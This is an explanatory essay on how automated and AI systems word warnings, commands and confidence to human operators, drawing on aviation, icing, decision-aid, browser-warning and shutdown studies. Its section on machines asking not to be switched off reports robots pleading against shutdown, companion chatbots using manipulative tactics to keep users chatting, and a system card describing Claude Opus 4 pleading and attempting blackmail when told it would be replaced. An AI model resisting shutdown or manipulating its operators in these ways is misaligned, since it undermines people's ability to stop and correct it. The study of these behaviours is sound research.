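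Even plainly worded warnings can fail. On a cargo flight that crashed in Cuba in 1993, the captain was busy looking for a light that marked the runway when the flight engineer hinted that the aircraft was not regaining speed. The crew later warned the captain explicitly of a stall, and he answered, "I got it, back off".

The recordings can't show that hints lead to crashes or that commands prevent them. For crashes, the researchers mostly had cockpit recordings, which capture private remarks between crew members, but for near misses they had only radio recordings, which mainly capture controllers giving instructions. Hints inside the cockpit were therefore much more likely to appear in the study if the aircraft crashed. The researchers also had no recordings of ordinary flights, where a quiet hint may often be enough.

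### Acknowledging a warning without acting on it

*The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) sorts listeners' responses into six types. Listeners can carry out what the speaker asks, decline it with good reason, ask questions, add information, dismiss the concern, or acknowledge it without acting on it ("token listening"). People who classified the same conversations agreed fairly well, with a reliability score of 0.73 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement.

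Under this scheme, refusing to comply can also be a good response. After birds disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549 in 2009, the controller offered the captain runways at a nearby airport. The captain considered the suggestions but knew he couldn't reach a runway, so he answered "Unable" and landed on the Hudson River, where everyone survived.

Token listening was rare, but its consequences could be severe. In 2021 a controller told the pilot of a small Cessna to climb immediately to 4,000 feet. The pilot repeated the instruction and said he was climbing. The controller saw that the aircraft was descending and told him so, but the plane crashed. In 1962 a South African crew confirmed an instruction to descend to 3,500 feet, then collided with another aircraft at 4,000 feet.

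The label may be unfair because it suggests that the listener only pretended to pay attention. The Cessna pilot might have been trying to climb and failing, perhaps because he could no longer tell which way the aircraft was moving. Pandolfo and colleagues accept that transcripts show what people did but not their attitudes.

For an AI system, the distinction matters less than whether the operator's actions match their words. Pressing "Acknowledge" on a shutdown message doesn't show that the operator has shut down the reactor. They may have meant to but closed the wrong valve. The system should check whether the reactor is stopping and, if it isn't, report that, as the Cessna pilot's controller did. Merely repeating the command would resemble the "Increase climb" that the Tupolev crew heard as they descended.

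A subordinate whose warnings are ignored may also need help from someone else. In 1999 a United Airlines crew got lost in thick fog after landing and ended up on an active runway. They reported this several times, in increasingly explicit terms, but the controller told them to stop talking and cleared another aircraft to take off. The pilots of that aircraft had heard the exchange and refused to move until someone established where the United crew was. The controller still insisted that the runway was clear, but she let them wait and then asked the United crew the questions that led her to their position. If an operator dismisses an AI system's warning about something serious, a second person who can see the warning and has the power to hold up the next step may achieve more than a more forceful message to the same operator.

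## Naming the problem or naming the action when time is short

The right response to ice on an aircraft depends on where the ice is. Ice on the wings can make them stall, or suddenly lose lift, and the pilot should then lower the nose and add power. Ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, can make that stall instead. The pilot then generally has to do almost the opposite, pulling back on the controls and retracting the flaps. Pilots often can't see the tailplane, so a system that detects ice could help them a great deal. Its designers must decide whether it should name the problem or the action.

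### The icing experiment

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) tested both kinds of message on 27 commercial pilots, in three groups of nine. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking caused by ice. The simulated ice was on the wings in eight approaches, on the tailplane in eight, and absent in four.

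One group had no aid. Another had a status display, or condition message, which gave the location of the ice. The last group had a command message, which gave the correct response. The information was right 70% of the time, as Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, report. (Sarter is one of the colleagues.)

Pilots stalled 30% of the time with no aid, 18% of the time with an aid that was right, and 89% of the time with an aid that was wrong. The figures for pilots with an aid combine displays that gave commands and displays that named the condition. When the information was wrong, both kinds left pilots worse off than having no aid, but commands did more harm than condition messages. Errors also did more harm when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

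Correct information lowered the stall rate by 12 percentage points and wrong information raised it by 59, so one wrong message cancelled the benefit of about five correct ones. At 70% accuracy, pilots with an aid would have stalled about 39% of the time (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), more often than pilots without one. The aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time just to match the stall rate without it. These estimates are rough because the groups were small and pilots might follow a more accurate aid more readily, which would make its remaining errors more harmful.

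The two displays contained nearly the same information. A trained pilot who knows that the ice is on the tailplane should know how to respond, and one who reads the response for a tailplane stall can infer where the ice is. The wording still mattered, which is a little surprising. One plausible reason is that a pilot can compare "ice on the tailplane" directly with what the aircraft is doing, but has to infer the problem from a command before making that comparison, and may already be moving the controls.

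Many pilots would have had little else to check the aid against. In a survey that Bragg and colleagues describe, 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they mainly detect and diagnose ice by looking for it, which doesn't help much with ice on the tailplane at night.

### What a command saves and what it removes

An operator has to notice a problem, diagnose it, choose an action and carry it out. "Reactor 2: coolant flow low" helps with the diagnosis, but the operator still has to decide whether to stop the reactor, open a backup valve or find out whether the flow sensor has failed. "Stop reactor 2" removes that decision, which could save a lot of time. But if the sensor has failed, an operator who sees only "Stop reactor 2" has no indication that the coolant flow gauge is the one to check.

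Sarter and Schroeder conclude that condition messages may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Taken literally, that would rule out almost every command, including those of TCAS. Bragg and colleagues, drawing on the same experiment, suggest that commands may be better when a problem needs an immediate response, and condition messages when there is more time or a wrong action would have very severe consequences.

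This is more useful, but it doesn't settle the case they studied. Their example of an urgent problem is a stall, where the wrong response can also be disastrous. Designers therefore need to compare how likely the aid is to be wrong with how likely the pilot is to be wrong or too slow without a command.

### Adding a recommendation to the evidence

In the icing experiment, pilots saw either the problem or the action, but a message can contain both, as in "Coolant flow has halved. Stop reactor 2." *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar combination with 142 students, who had to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. The choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and the importance of each factor changed between missions.

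Every student did half the missions with a recommendation and half without. Some students had only the raw facts, while others also had charts that scored each vehicle on the three factors. Both the charts and the recommendations could be wrong. The system recommended the better vehicle on 82.5% of missions.

Students chose correctly 89% of the time with recommendations and 85% without. They also made correct decisions slightly faster, in 16.1 seconds instead of 17.4. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have scored only 82.5%, so they must have overruled a fair number of the wrong ones.

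Researchers have worried that people stop checking the evidence once they have a recommendation. Students who had charts showed a slight sign of this, correctly judging whether the information was accurate on 93% of missions with a recommendation and 94% without one. That difference is hardly a reason to withhold recommendations. However, these students had to judge accuracy after every mission, so they had an unusually good reason to check.

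The charts improved the students' choices only when they came with a recommendation. Students given both chose correctly 91% of the time, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds because the overall test of whether charts helped more alongside recommendations was not significant. Correct decisions took an average of 14.2 seconds without charts and 19.9 seconds with the simpler charts, but only 15.7 seconds with more detailed charts that used symbols to show how the system had calculated each score. A good layout can therefore show more of the reasoning without adding much reading time.

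Recommendations worked much better here than in the icing experiment, where a wrong message usually led to a stall. The system was more accurate, and the students could check its recommendation against facts on the same screen. They also had a minute for each mission and typically used less than a third of it. An operator in an emergency may have none of these advantages.

### How time pressure changes the use of AI advice

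In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people to act as doctors and prescribe medicines to sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw its recommendation, with a short explanation, before they answered. Others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation.

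In the larger of the two experiments, 316 people treated aliens for 20 minutes. Some had no timer. Others had two timers, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per patient. The score in the table counts the best medicine as 1 and the second-best as 0.5. Flawed advice includes wrong and second-best recommendations.

| | No AI | AI advice first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
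| Score, no timers | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Score, timers | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Seconds per patient, no timers | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per patient, timers | 44 | 41 | 55 |
| Flawed advice followed, no timers | – | 41% | 36% |
| Flawed advice followed, timers | – | 59% | 44% |

Without timers, showing the advice before or after the participant's own answer made no reliable difference. With timers, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per patient and scored about as well, but they followed flawed advice much more often. At those speeds, someone who saw the advice first could treat about 29 patients in 20 minutes, for a total score of about 22. Someone who had to answer first could treat about 22 patients, for a total of about 17. Without timers, both would total about 12 in the same time.

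So showing the advice immediately was the better choice under time pressure, provided a wrong prescription means losing only a point. If a mistake could kill the patient, the extra 14 seconds might be worth taking. The table also gives little support for withholding advice altogether when people are in a hurry, since those without it had by far the lowest scores.

An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated five-minute periods with and without timers. People who had worked with a timer stayed fast after it disappeared, which may explain why the experiment found no reliable rise in overreliance under time pressure. Operators who get used to approving messages quickly during a crisis might similarly keep doing so when they have time to check.

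*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) compared time pressure with financial pressure. In the study, 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People are right only about 55% of the time on this task, so participants could not rely much on their own judgment. For each review, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

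Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three conditions:

- In the baseline condition, they earned 50 cents for each correct answer.
- Under payment pressure, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer.
- Under time pressure, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

One group saw only the AI's answer. Another also saw highlighted words that had influenced the answer, and the last group saw an explanation written by ChatGPT.

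The researchers measured how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. Time pressure lowered both rates in the two groups that saw explanations, most clearly in the group that saw ChatGPT's. Haduong and Smith think the deadline made people rely on the AI more. That would explain why they gave up more right answers, but it would also have led them to accept more of the AI's right answers. If both rates really fell, people became worse at telling good advice from bad. The evidence that they gave up more right answers is firmer, because a fuller statistical analysis found no clear effect on how often they accepted right advice.

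People took about 30 seconds per review without a deadline but only about 20 seconds with one, even though the deadline allowed more time. They may have rushed because the countdown made them anxious. A countdown beside a shutdown message, or a word such as "immediately", could have the same effect on an operator who has a minute to check a gauge.

Under financial pressure, by contrast, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice. Their accuracy hardly changed, since taking more care is not much use without evidence to examine.

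ChatGPT's explanations helped people use the advice well in the baseline condition, but pressure cancelled that benefit. The benefit itself is surprising, since ChatGPT could write an explanation for either answer. When an AI system composes its own messages, a hurried operator may wrongly treat a fluent reason for stopping a reactor as the same kind of evidence as a coolant reading.

### Saying how sure the system is

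A message can also state the system's confidence, as in "Coolant leak, 70% likely. Stop reactor 2." This might help in cases like the icing problem. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) note in *Supporting trust calibration* that operators usually know only an aid's overall reliability, which is little help in deciding whether to follow a particular piece of advice.

Suppose an aid sends 100 messages and 70 are right. If it doesn't show which ones are doubtful, an operator who follows them all makes 30 mistakes. If it marks 60 messages as 90% likely to be right and the other 40 as 40% likely, an operator who follows only the confident ones acts on 6 wrong messages, but has to decide alone what to do about the other 40.

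McGuirl and Sarter tested a display that showed continual updates of the icing aid's confidence. Pilots who had the display were better at judging when to trust the aid than pilots who knew only its overall reliability.

In a more recent test, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), people choosing between uncrewed vehicles used the automation's advice no more accurately and decided no faster when they could see its confidence. Their workload and trust did not change either. The paper contrasts this with earlier experiments in which people performed better with alarms that showed several levels of likelihood than with alarms that were only on or off. People in those experiments had a second task at the same time, so they may have felt they had less time to check and relied more on the stated likelihood.

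If that explanation is right, stated confidence should help most when the operator is too busy to verify the message, though it still has to be accurate. These experiments used confidence displays and graded alarms, which are different from a confident tone. An AI system that writes "There is definitely a coolant leak" may sound surer than one that writes "90% likely" but be right no more often.

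### When a bare command is defensible

A bare command makes sense if following it would do less harm, on average, than leaving the operator to work out what to do. For an operator who obeys every command, this condition can be written as:

(1 − a) × W < (1 − b) × L

Here a is the share of commands that are right, b is the chance that an operator who sees only a condition message will take the right action in time, W is the harm from obeying a wrong command, and L is the harm from failing to take the right action in time. The time available matters because it changes b.

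In a hypothetical plant, 95% of commands are right, and failing to deal with a coolant problem in time counts as a loss of 10. An operator who reads only "coolant flow low" takes the right action 60% of the time with ten seconds to act and 99% of the time with two minutes. The table shows the expected loss for each kind of message.

| | Bare command | Condition message, 10 seconds | Condition message, 2 minutes |
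|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong command causes a brief needless shutdown (W = 1) | 0.05 | 4 | 0.1 |
| A wrong command causes serious damage (W = 10) | 0.5 | 4 | 0.1 |

With ten seconds to act, a command is better than naming the problem, even if a wrong command does as much harm as a missed problem. With two minutes, a command is better only if a wrong one does little harm. If a wrong command and a missed problem do equal harm, a command has to be right more than 60% of the time to be worth using with ten seconds available, and more than 99% of the time with two minutes.

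The icing aid fails this test. Pilots without it avoided a stall 70% of the time, and its information was right 70% of the time, so obeying it would not have improved their results even if they had carried out every correct command perfectly.

Passing the test justifies giving a command, but not leaving out the reason. The more detailed charts in the vehicle experiment added about 1.5 seconds to a correct decision, and "coolant flow has halved" should take no longer to read. A command without a reason is defensible only when the operator lacks even that much time or can't check the reason. In most other cases, the system can give the command first and the reason immediately after, so the operator can start to act and still has a chance of noticing a mistake.

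## Machines that ask not to be switched off

A shutdown message can also urge the operator to leave a system running, and that system may be the one sending it. An off switch only works if somebody presses it, so it matters whether such a message can stop people from pressing it or slow them down.

### A robot that was scared of the dark

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a Nao, the small humanoid robot also used as experimenter and coach in the obedience studies. They thought they were testing a new algorithm. They planned a week of activities with the robot and then answered its questions about their preferences, while an experimenter secretly controlled it from another room.

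The robot was sociable with some participants. It joked and talked about itself, claiming for example that it had once eaten a pizza as big as it was. With the others it was purely functional, recording each answer and moving on.

The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that saving the data might take some time, and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." For half of the participants, the robot said "No! Please do not switch me off!" and that it was scared that "it will not brighten up again". For the other half, it stayed silent.

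Of the 43 people who heard the robot object, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no objection. That is a large effect for one short outburst, but the sample was small, and the true share of people who would leave the robot on after an objection could be from about 17% to 44%. Whether the robot had been sociable or functional made no reliable difference to this choice.

The researchers asked all 14 people who left the robot on to explain why, and some gave more than one reason. Eight said they felt sorry for it because it was afraid, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose. Two were curious whether the robot would keep interacting, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by what the robot said.

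The objection combined a refusal, a polite request and a statement of fear, and the researchers compared it only with silence. The reasons participants gave suggest that the fear accounted for much of the effect, but the experiment can't show whether "Please do not switch me off" would have been enough. Participants also lost nothing by giving in. Nobody needed the robot to be off, so leaving it on was not overcompliance in the way that leaving a faulty reactor controller running would be.

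### Why the functional robot delayed people most

Most people who heard the objection switched the robot off anyway, but many took longer to do it. The table shows the average time before people first tried to switch the robot off, counted from the end of the experimenter's announcement or, if the robot objected, from the end of its objection.

| | Robot stayed silent | Robot objected |
|---|---|---|
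| Sociable robot | 5.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Functional robot | 4.3 seconds | 14.4 seconds |

The functional robot's objection made people hesitate about ten seconds longer, while the same words from the sociable robot made little difference. Horstmann and colleagues had expected people to hesitate longest over the sociable robot. They suggest that a sudden emotional outburst clashed with people's impression of the functional robot as a machine, and that people needed time to make sense of it. People who had found the robot more likeable felt more stress afterwards but did not hesitate longer.

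This explanation is plausible, but the result needs some caution. Based on the averages, the figure of 14.4 seconds comes from only about 14 people, and their times varied so much that a few very long pauses could account for most of it. The table also leaves out everyone who never tried to switch the robot off, who were presumably the most reluctant. No participant heard the functional robot say something unexpected but unemotional, such as "Switching off now will delete the schedule." People might have paused just as long over that. They might also have paused because they took the outburst for a malfunction.

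If the finding holds, it matters for control rooms, because plant software is normally as businesslike as the functional robot. A plea could disconcert an operator who has only ever read messages like "Coolant flow normal" from the system. Ten seconds can matter, since pilots should start to respond to a TCAS command within five.

An earlier paper, *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), found that a robot's behaviour before the plea can matter in another way. Participants played a code-breaking game for eight minutes with the iCat, a 38 cm robot with a movable face. The robot gave either clever or poor suggestions, and it either asked politely whether it could make one or insisted that it was its turn. When the experimenter told participants to switch it off, it begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

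People took an average of 34.5 seconds to switch off a robot that was both clever and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds if it was neither. Either quality alone made a smaller difference: the average was 15.3 seconds for the clever but disagreeable robot and 17.7 for the agreeable one that wasn't clever. The threefold difference appeared only when the robot had both qualities, and just eight people met that robot. Bartneck and colleagues advise great care with the results. The robot begged in every condition, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the begging had.

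Operators might be more reluctant to switch off an AI system they find useful and pleasant to work with than a poor one. That may be sensible, since they lose more by stopping a useful system. But useful advice in the past is no evidence about whether the system is working properly now.

### An invitation compared with an instruction

All 38 participants in Bartneck and colleagues' analysis switched the robot off, although they had read that doing so would permanently erase its memory and personality. In Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, nearly a third of those who heard the robot's plea left it on, although apparently much less was at stake for the robot. If people in the earlier experiment had been equally likely to leave the robot on, the chance of all 38 switching it off would have been less than one in 100,000.

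Chance therefore doesn't explain the difference, but several other things could, because the robots and their pleas also differed. The most obvious is what the experimenter said. Bartneck's participants knew from the start that they would have to switch the robot off, and an experimenter then told them to do it. Horstmann's participants were told only that they could switch it off if they liked. In the beetle experiments, too, far more people refused when the experimenter said the decision was theirs.

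Participants differed on whether the invitation gave them a free choice. Asked whether it sounded like a request (1) or a free choice (5), they gave an average of 2.9, with answers spread widely across the scale. Some evidently thought the experimenter wanted the robot off. Even so, an operator with a supervisor's order or a site rule to "Stop the system" is in a position closer to that of Bartneck's participants, so the 30% who gave in to the Nao are probably a poor guide to what that operator would do.

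Other research that Horstmann and colleagues describe also suggests that people may feel for a machine and still follow a human's instruction to harm it. In one study, Bartneck and colleagues repeated a version of Milgram's procedure with a robot as the learner. Every participant went up to 450 volts, compared with 40% in the matching version with a human learner, although many felt uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot. In another study, everyone told to smash a small robot with a hammer did so.

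The closest case to an operator under orders is a person whom a robot asks to do something a human has just ruled out. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, warn that accepting such a request can do harm when it goes against a superior's wishes or the person's own better judgment. They tested how attitudes to robots affect the choice. Oberlender and Erel (2025) report in *It was Tragic* that people with positive attitudes were more likely to grant the robot's request not to be turned off, and those with negative attitudes were more likely to turn it off. Horstmann and colleagues similarly found that the objection did not delay people with strongly negative attitudes to robots. A company that chooses enthusiasts to supervise its AI systems may therefore be choosing the people most affected by a plea.

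### Switching off a machine that says nothing

People can feel uneasy about switching off a machine even if it doesn't object. Oberlender and Erel asked 40 students to sort screws while an industrial robot arm followed their movements as if it were interested. About two minutes later, the students pressed a button to turn it off. For half of them, all the motors cut out at once, as they do in most robots. For the rest, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the motors stopped.

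Most of the students who saw the motors cut out described the arm as if it had died. Most of those who saw it fold said something closer to "went to sleep", and they also rated it more likeable, more intelligent and more alive. The arm had no face or voice, and the students knew it only as a machine collecting data.

The experiment measured what people thought after they had pressed the button, so it can't show whether an ugly shutdown makes them slower to press it next time. If it does, a gentler shutdown might help. But the arm kept moving while it folded, and an emergency stop has to prevent that.

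### When people say goodbye to a chatbot

The largest recent experiments on machines that resist the end of an interaction concern AI companions, chatbots that companies market as friends or partners. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked how six such apps respond when users say goodbye. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. The researchers counted attempts to hold the user back in 37.4% of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps, ranging from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. They found none in the sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

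They then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 15.9 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 41.7 seconds | 0.9 |
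| "You're leaving already?" and a remark about just getting to know each other | 43.1 seconds | 1.0 |
| "You're just going to leave?" and a complaint about getting no answer | 55.1 seconds | 1.5 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm, with "No, you're not going" | 63.3 seconds | 1.6 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 97.8 seconds | 3.6 |

Of the five tactics, the plea most like the Nao robot's kept people in the conversation for the shortest time. The promise of one more thing kept them longest, about six times as long as a friendly goodbye. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, this promise worked equally well after a 5-minute chat and a 15-minute one, so its effect did not depend on building up a relationship.

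People who stayed longer had not necessarily given in. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people sent at least one more message, and about three quarters of these people said again that they were leaving. Many were being polite. Others pushed back, like the person who told the pleading Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". In the statistical analysis, curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept responding, while guilt and enjoyment did not. This differs from the pity that the Nao's listeners described. A stranger's feelings about a chat ending may seem less serious than fear of being switched off, and Jessie's users had already decided to leave.

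In a further study, 1,137 people read one of the replies and imagined that it came from an app they used. Those who read the plea rated their likelihood of abandoning the app at 70 on a 100-point scale, compared with 46 for those who read a neutral reply. The promise of one more thing did not raise the rating, which was 43, although people saw it as more manipulative than the neutral reply.

Operators would probably also find it hard to ignore a message that mentions important information without giving it. "Before you stop the controller, there is a reading you should see" might delay a careful operator more than begging would, because a careful operator ought to check relevant readings. If the reading matters, the system could state it in the same sentence, so withholding it only makes the operator stay to find out what it is.

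### Language models that argue back

Unlike a robot scripted with one line, a language model can respond to whatever the operator says. Developers already test how their models react to the prospect of being shut down. In a system card published in May 2025, Anthropic described scenarios in which its model Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and was given information that it would soon be replaced. The model tended to email pleas to decision makers when it had that option, and often attempted blackmail when it had little other choice but to accept being replaced.

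*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) grades such reactions by counting a model as resisting if it pleads, bargains, plays on the user's guilt, asks the user to argue on its behalf, or tries to have itself copied or kept running in any form. Accepting the decision and helping with the handover count as the opposite. Tests like these show what models write, but not how a reader would act. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have had a language model plead with human participants not to stop it.

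The best available evidence on how persuasive such a model could be comes from conversations on other topics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of these, the persuader argued for a position on a British policy issue, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

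The models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among participants who started out against the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. An operator who has decided to stop a system also starts out against the position that it should stay on. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and professional fundraisers increased it by about 7 pence.

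The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against an AI. Across groups, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how far people's views moved. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that also found factual content to be a main source of AI persuasion, but gave mixed results on whether tailoring messages to the individual helps.

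A model would probably persuade more operators with reasons than with a plea. "Stopping reactor 2 will spoil the batch, strain the vessel and take 14 hours to reverse" gives an operator three things to worry about, and all three may be true. That is partly reassuring, because an operator should take true reasons into account, whereas a machine's fear is not evidence about whether the reactor is safe.

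False claims in the experiments persuaded people about as well as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had made things up. A long list of reasons can therefore make operators more willing to leave a system running without making them better at judging when they should. Developers' rules against manipulation may reduce false claims, but operators can't count on that.

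These conversations typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes, and an operator in an emergency won't spend that long debating with software. A system that can send only one short line loses the advantage the models had over the debaters. It may still persuade, since the restricted model moved people by nearly ten points compared with an unrelated chat. The risk is probably greater in decisions without a deadline, such as whether to suspend an AI agent that has behaved oddly for a week. There the operator has time for a long conversation, and the system could be the main source of information about its own behaviour.

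The models in these experiments also produced arguments for policies and a charity, never on their own behalf. An operator might discount arguments from a system with an apparent stake in the outcome. But many people assume that machines have no interests, and they may treat a system's case for staying on as neutral expert advice.

### When the system asks to be stopped

A system may also ask the operator to switch it off. A reactor controller might detect that two of its sensors disagree and send the message "Automatic feed control is unreliable. Stop the controller and switch valve 12 to manual." None of the experiments above included a machine asking for its own shutdown, so they offer only indirect evidence about how people would respond.

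Such a message is slightly paradoxical, because to act on it the operator has to trust a system's report that it can't be trusted. In practice this rarely matters, because even a mistaken report means the controller is faulty, since it has misjudged its own condition. Either way, the operator has a good reason to take it out of service, provided that manual control is safe.

Operators should not automatically obey a controller's request to be shut down just because stopping usually seems cautious. Stopping the controller might remove the only automatic protection against overheating, and an attacker who wanted that protection gone could forge the request.

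People seem to need little persuasion to stop when they lose nothing by it, as with the silent Nao and in the versions of Milgram's experiment where obeying meant stopping. Wording could matter more for operators who depend on a system and have had little practice working without it. They have something to lose by stopping, and may look for a reason to think the warning is a glitch.

An emotional version, such as "Please switch me off, I can't cope", might lengthen the delay. The functional robot's outburst delayed people even though it was plainly worded, and a cry for help from a reactor controller would be at least as strange. Researchers could test this with Horstmann and colleagues' set-up by having the functional robot either report a memory error or beg to be switched off, and by paying participants for every extra minute they keep it running.

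## Browser warnings and clinical alerts tested at scale

The people who heard the Nao robot object to being switched off had probably never heard such a message before. Operators usually get familiar messages and have often dismissed similar ones. Web browsers and hospital prescribing systems show so many warnings that researchers can compare different wordings during ordinary browsing or work.

### What people do when a browser warns them

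When a browser opens a secure connection, it checks the website's certificate, a digital document used to verify the site's identity. If the check fails, an attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have let the certificate expire or set it up wrongly. The browser usually can't tell which, so it shows a connection warning and lets the user decide whether to continue.

Laboratory experiments had suggested that people ignore most of these warnings, but in one experiment more than 40% of participants said being in a laboratory had influenced their choice. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, avoided this problem by recording how people responded to 25.4 million real warnings in Chrome and Firefox. They counted connection warnings as well as warnings about malware (sites that spread harmful software) and phishing (sites that imitate others to steal passwords).

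| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded each type of warning except Chrome's connection warning. Users of both browsers were more likely to heed malware and phishing warnings than connection warnings, because connection warnings are often wrong and the others almost never are. They may also have found malware and phishing more frightening.

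Some of the 37-point gap between the two connection warnings comes from how the browsers worked rather than from better wording or design. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone leaves one faulty site but ignores the warning on another and visits it nine times. Firefox shows two warnings and records that the user ignored 50% of them, while Chrome shows ten and records 90%. In a later test, Google briefly ran a version of Firefox's warning in Chrome, and the share of warnings that users heeded rose from about 30% to 44%. Design therefore seems to explain between a third and a half of the gap.

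Technical skill did not make people more likely to heed warnings. Firefox users on Linux, who are probably more technical than average, continued past 34.8% of phishing warnings, while Windows users continued past 8.9%, even though Linux gives no extra protection against phishing.

People also decided quickly. Among Chrome users shown a connection warning, 47% of those who continued did so within 1.5 seconds, and 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of the warnings. An operator in a hurry probably won't open a "Details" panel either, so any reason that matters to the decision should be in the message itself.

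Chrome's text did name the specific fault, and users responded differently to different faults. They continued past 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer, the most common fault, but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. They also clicked through the common warning faster. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as a sign of fatigue, but they also consider another explanation. An untrusted certificate produces the same warning on every visit, while an expired one triggers a warning on a site that used to work. If that explains the difference, users were responding sensibly to a change.

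### A clearer text and a more prominent button

Until 2014, Chrome's connection warning was headed "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and explained that the certificate came from "an entity that is not trusted by your computer's operating system". *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes how their team, mostly at Google, replaced it with one headed "Your connection is not private". A single sentence below the new heading warned that attackers might be trying to steal information from the site, such as passwords, messages or credit cards. On a standard readability formula, the old text scored at an eleventh-grade level and the new text between sixth and seventh grade.

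The team tested whether people understood the new text using one-question surveys, which drew 7,537 responses. Each survey showed either the new text or the text of one of four existing browser warnings. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. The two options were that a hacker might read the email, which was correct, or that the computer might get malware, so random guessing would have scored 50%. With the new text, 49.2% answered correctly, compared with 37.7% for Chrome's old text. The old text had misled people, and the new text only brought them up to the level of chance. Most people also overestimated how much information was at risk, whichever text they read.

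The team then tested the text and a new layout on users of pre-release versions of Chrome. The new layout made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing to the site behind the word "Advanced".

| Text | Layout | Warnings heeded | Warnings shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% | 4,633 |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 4,528 |

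Rewriting the text raised compliance by 1.2 percentage points, but given the sample sizes, the true effect could be anywhere from about −1 to 3 points. Changing the layout as well raised it by another 26 points. The button for continuing was slightly larger with the new text because its label was longer, which may have hidden a small benefit from the rewrite. Nobody tested the old text in the new layout, so the clearer text might have helped more there.

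Google released the grey version in August 2014. Among ordinary users who shared their statistics, compliance rose from 37% of 24.7 million warnings to 62% of 20.2 million. Felt summed up the result in a talk as "Opinionated design works where text fails". Compliance was still 61% several months later, so novelty doesn't explain the increase.

This is very strong evidence that layout can raise compliance, but it doesn't show that people made better decisions, because the team couldn't tell which warnings concerned real attacks. Understanding had barely improved, so users probably became more willing to comply without getting better at telling an attack from a faulty certificate. Some may have left only because they never found the hidden link.

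A large "Stop reactor 2" button next to a hidden "Keep running" link would probably increase needless shutdowns as well as justified ones. The same technique could also favour the riskier choice if, for example, an AI agent's approval request had a bright "Approve" button and an inconspicuous "Reject" link.

### How often clinicians override alerts

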